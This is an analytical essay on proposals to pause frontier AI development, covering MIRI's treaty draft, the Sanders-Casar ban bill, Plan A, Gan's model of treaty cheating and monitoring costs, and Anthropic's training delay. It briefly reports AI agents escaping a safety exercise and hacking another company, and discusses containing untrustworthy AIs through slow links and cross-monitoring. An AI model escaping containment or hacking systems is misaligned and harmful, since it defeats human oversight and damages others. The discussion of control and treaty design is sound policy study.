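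Without such updates, the limit would soon permit much more than intended. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would match one that takes 243 times as many today. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could refuse if its own companies wanted a higher limit. Under the 1946 plan, the international authority would have had laboratories to keep track of technical changes. The supervised training runs in MIRI's draft, which use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, partly serve this purpose because inspectors could see what each amount of computation can achieve.

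A sudden discovery would be more dangerous than steady progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would take almost two years off the waits calculated above, possibly with no warning. A different approach to AI might need so little computation that counting chips would be useless. Scher and colleagues answer that the research restrictions can extend to other approaches, but they admit that the agreement would fail if one that needed far less hardware succeeded. This limits the plan but does not justify delaying restrictions, because unrestricted research makes such a discovery more likely.

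### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national ban on superintelligent AI in the United States. The bill goes much further than Sanders's earlier draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would have slowed the growth of American computing power by halting new data centres, but would not have restricted what companies did with the chips they had. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that, when announcing the new bill, the sponsors cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

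The bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most kinds of mental work, and any system that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Sanders and Casar's outline of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets prison terms of up to 20 years and compares them with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

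The compute limit is ten times MIRI's. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall below the limit, although it scores almost the same as GPT-5, which is well above the limit.

The bill would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Like the limits that opponents of mirror bacteria want, this rule restricts the steps that lead to a dangerous technology. It also covers dangerous models that needed too little computation to be caught by a limit on training. But a developer can be sure that a model has one of these traits only after training it, so the traits give less warning than a limit on computation.

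They also describe AI that people already use. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' press release attributed both abilities to today's models. On that reading, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current products. The bill might also criminalize people who have downloaded an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, since it bans possession and punishes recklessness as well as intent. Congress could avoid this by setting a measurable level for each trait, but it would then have to decide how much automation of research to allow.

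A ban in one country would affect the world's progress only briefly if MIRI's estimate of six months is right. The sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American ban would apply even if those efforts failed. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral, though he would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. In November Casar proposed a narrower bill for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs and builds better AI. The September bill uses that term once without defining it, so the narrower bill would have to distinguish self-improvement from ordinary help with programming.

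## A pause close to human-level AI

MIRI's draft would stop AI development well short of human ability. Others would let it continue until AI is about as capable as the best human experts, stop there, and use those systems to work out how to build anything stronger safely. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the most detailed plan of this kind, Plan A, in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the group's scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

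### How Plan A would work

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. It explains how the deal could work even though each government expects the other to cheat. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that the other side can audit. The forecasters think the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and chip makers keep customer records. Equipment to monitor what the chips do would take another year or two to develop.

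MIRI's draft sets a fixed limit, while Plan A lets companies keep training new models below a capability ceiling that both governments raise together in the early 2030s. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of how long such a deal could last, Gan (2026) gives 2035 as the year the ceiling stops rising and 2040 as the year development restarts.

During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. In case these AIs are untrustworthy, their data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. The forecasters think these safeguards could contain an AI at the level of top human experts but not a superintelligence, so they put the pause between the two.

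The essay also explains why the pause should not last much longer. Agreements decay, as the Iran deal did. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might need little more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Better chips and training methods would eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous model. MIRI would address the last problem by tightly restricting research for decades. Plan A also slows research on training methods, but it relies more on finishing the safety work in time.

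### The case for waiting

A late pause would give safety researchers better tools than today's models, because an AI that can do an expert's work could test thousands of ideas about alignment. Supporters of an immediate pause reply that the same AI would also speed up capability research, probably by more than safety research, since progress in capability is easier to measure. It could also let a few people do research that once took a large team, which would make secret work harder to catch. Inspectors could at least try to control what the AIs work on in declared data centres, so these objections apply mainly to hidden projects and to the years before the pause begins.

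Waiting would also make the danger clearer, and people who want to wait often say that current models are not dangerous enough to justify stopping. But governments cannot stop an industry on the day they become convinced it is dangerous. MIRI's draft allows 120 days just to find the chips. Gan's model uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, AI covers the second half of that distance in about three months. A government that decided to stop at the halfway point and needed three months to do it would be too late to prevent AI from surpassing human scientists.

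Political will might be greater later, especially if AI takes many people's jobs. It has grown as the danger has become more visible; the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, cited the escape of OpenAI's agents. But human-level AI would also be worth far more money, so companies would lobby harder against a pause and governments would have more to lose by agreeing to one. Pausing was easier for the biologists of 1974 because their technology had no customers. Nobody can tell whether public anger or commercial interest would grow faster.

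If governments paused AI early and nothing terrible seemed close, voters might refuse to support another pause when it mattered more. Those who want to pause now expect a first pause to make later ones easier, because it would build the inspection system and show the public that stopping is possible. Biology gives their view some support. Influenza researchers paused voluntarily in 2012, and American officials then suspended risky virus research in 2014 and again in 2025. But those pauses barely affected the public, so they are weak evidence about a pause that held back a major industry. Governments could also get some of the benefits of an early pause without pausing, by registering chips and training inspectors now.

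In November 2026, after METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its earlier rate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, two years before the agreement in Plan A. That milestone is reached when a company would rather depend on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, no longer wants to wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. If China raced ahead regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

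The forecast may be wrong. As recently as August, the group's most bullish member gave such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But when forecasts can change this much in three months, it is hard to plan to stop at the right moment.

### How much time a pause leaves for a response

A pause between rivals can hold only if each has time to respond when the other cheats. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model:

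months to catch up = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the progress it gets from the leader divided by the progress it makes on its own, at the moment the leader halts. With u at 3.9 and δ at 13%, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and derived the other numbers from them. In the full model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

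Both countries then agree to pause, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with, although the visible gap in capability is the same. The time it needs to catch up, which is also the time available to respond, falls from 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two.

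Gan next asks whether inspections could deter cheating at a price both countries would pay. He gives each country a score of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and escapes detection, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. A country then does better by complying if the chance of being caught is at least:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

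When the response window is shorter, inspectors must work faster to reach 32%, which costs more. With Gan's numbers, the cost to each country is 10.3 divided by the response window in months. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, the amount it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
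| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.89 months | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs exceed the value of cooperation, and the agreement is no longer self-sustaining. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. The 18.9-month figure varies greatly with the assumptions.

| Change to Gan's example | Response window at the start | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
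| None | 12 months | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12 months | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10 months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 12 months | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal in compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | Month 12.4 |

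Safety research helps by making compliance more valuable. If the agreement obliges the follower to match the leader's research, a pause that both countries keep becomes safer, but cheating becomes no more rewarding. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating therefore falls from 32% to 27%, and each country is willing to pay more for inspections.

Equal compute makes a pause harder because a follower with as many chips as the leader depends less on learning from the leader. Halting the leader hardly slows such a follower, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, these two countries could begin an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

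The scores and costs are assumptions, and Gan says some of them have no evidence behind them, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The more reliable result is that the response window shrinks as computing power grows, which happens in every variant he tries that has one to begin with.

His standard for successful monitoring is also low, since a 32% chance of detection leaves a cheat with a 68% chance of success. To catch nine cheats in ten, governments would have to pay about 5.2 each at the start of the pause, more than three times what cooperation is worth to them. But a follower that overtook a paused leader might not win. In Gan's example, a leader that did nothing for 36 months and then restarted would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The model therefore assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable.

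Another result bears on Fred Iklé's question of what happens after a violation is detected. In Gan's calculation, a full-speed race in the AI Futures Project's scenario carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that level, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more believable. Cooperation could then sustain itself only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

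### What happens if chip growth stops too

In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during a pause only because computing power grows. If the agreement also froze the number and speed of chips, the catch-up time would stay constant. With Gan's fitted values, it would be about 15 months rather than the original 12, because the follower also couldn't add chips while cheating. Monitoring would remain practical for as long as the freeze held.

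A freeze would not help if the response window were too short from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would still catch up in about five months. The freeze would also have to cover chip factories and hidden chips. Secret research on better training methods would start shrinking the window again. But a freeze would remove the largest predictable cause of that shrinkage.

Plan A instead holds back progress in training methods and lets AI improve mainly through more chips. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates in its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would once have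 taken a year would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

Most of this growth comes before the pause. From 2034 to 2040, Plan A's compute grows only 1.3-fold to twofold a year, while Gan assumes fourfold growth. Plan A also makes training methods public, which would leave the two countries nearly equal. If a 12-month lead again counts as decisive, Gan's formula for equal countries gives 22 to 60 months of cooperation at these slower rates, instead of 12.4. The five-year pause would be just possible at the slowest rate. Even that is probably optimistic, because Gan's countries stop when AI can automate engineering, and a secret project starting with expert-level AI would advance faster.

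Forethought's figures leave governments too little time to deliberate, so Plan A prepares the response in advance. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would run only while they received coded messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. Either country could then shut down or destroy the other's chips as soon as it detected a violation.

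Forethought doubts that a government would punish a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would here stop the victim from responding. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of their economies. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might have to decide whether to punish a cheat without human approval. That would speed up the response, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

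Forethought would prefer to limit chips first and let training methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy them if they had built too many. The main drawback is that adding chips is probably the safer way to make AI more capable, because large models can reason in words that people can read, and some smaller, more efficient designs might not. Better methods are also more likely than chips to leak to hidden projects. Forethought is unsure which path is safer overall. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, one of the plan's authors concedes that a version limiting compute would be "more enforceable".

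### Setting the pause by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 is modeled on the Iran nuclear deal. Governments would base the limit on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from a permitted AI model to a dangerous one, rather than on whether the permitted model is itself dangerous. They would set the limit so that this would take at least two to three years. The proposal defines AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack on people.

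The long period is a safety margin. The author who proposed it wants at least one real year to respond, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. METR's estimate shows why the margin has to be so wide. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as its historical rate. At those speeds, work that once took three years could take between one year and about two years and four months.

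Governments could adjust which models they permit, how many chips they permit, or both. A stronger model with fewer chips might leave the same breakout time as a weaker model with more. If someone published a better training method, the authorities would lower the limits to compensate, and might order companies to delete their best models.

A company with a nearly dangerous AI model may be closer to a dangerous one than it looks, just as a country with 20% enriched uranium is closer to weapons-grade uranium than that figure suggests. As the Iran case showed, about 90% of the enrichment work is done by that point. According to the proposal, AI is harder to control than uranium because AI progress speeds up, while each pound of enriched uranium takes the same amount of work as the last. That is true of the quantity of finished material but not of the level of enrichment, which matters more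 for breakout time.

The correction strengthens the proposal's main argument. In both technologies the last stage can be the fastest, so a limit set just below the dangerous level leaves very little time. Enrichment speeds up because few unwanted atoms remain, while AI development speeds up because AI helps with the research. Engineers can calculate exactly how much enrichment work is left, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI research.

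It is doubtful that a breakout time of two to three years is still achievable. The proposal's author thinks that AI capable of improving itself is one to two years away and that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If companies deleted every model better than those open ones, the breakout time at the current pace would be about 18 to 32 months. Limits on chips would lengthen it further. But the researchers who built the deleted models would still know how to build them, as Iran's engineers still knew how to run advanced centrifuges, and could probably do it faster the second time. The biological half of the definition is even harder to assess, because no large trial has measured how much the newest models help a beginner in the laboratory.

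### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next leading model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety-related projects. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a follow-up to a September essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development.

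The delay hurt the company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says their lead over Chinese models is usually no more than 6 to 12 months.

The pause probably had a tiny effect on the world's progress. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it postponed dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Anthropic's competitors did not stop, and Anthropic continued with smaller experiments. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not direct observation. It also doesn't account for Anthropic's stated purpose of improving security, which could make its next model safer even if the rest of the industry did not slow down.

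A whole country could pause for longer, but it would face the same problem. In Gan's scenario, a leading country can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, spending those months on safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If it cannot, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%, because the follower goes on to build its own dangerous system.

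Amodei nevertheless thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down only in the United States cannot be enough. They disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take, and Anthropic's delay is too short to show who is right.

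### Pauses that end when a condition is met

Some proposals would end a pause when developers reach a goal instead of on a fixed date. The biologists of 1974 and 2012 did something similar when they waited for safety rules. They could easily tell when the rules existed, but it is much harder to tell when AI is safe enough. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. That goal is sensible, but a company and its critics could disagree indefinitely about whether anyone had reached it.

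Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested more measurable limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Pachocki acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game it. A model that never used the letter Z, for example, would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They think such a limit would be useful alongside others but weaker than some alternatives.

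Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it in their own AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slower development would gain an extra year or two.

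Limiting how companies use their computing power might do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share that goes to making AI more capable, with auditors checking how each company uses its chips. In their example, a company starts by using 64% of its computing power for this. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Companies could use the remaining chips to serve customers or study safety, so they would lose less money than in a full stop. However, a company that broke the rule could quickly switch those chips back to capability research.

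These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's staff or its model, so they may share the same errors. Larsen and Dean do not expect a one-year pause to be enough, and want governments to use the year to negotiate Plan A or MIRI's agreement. A cap like theirs would require the audits of computing power that either agreement needs, and having those audits in place would make it easier to start a longer pause before the year ran out.
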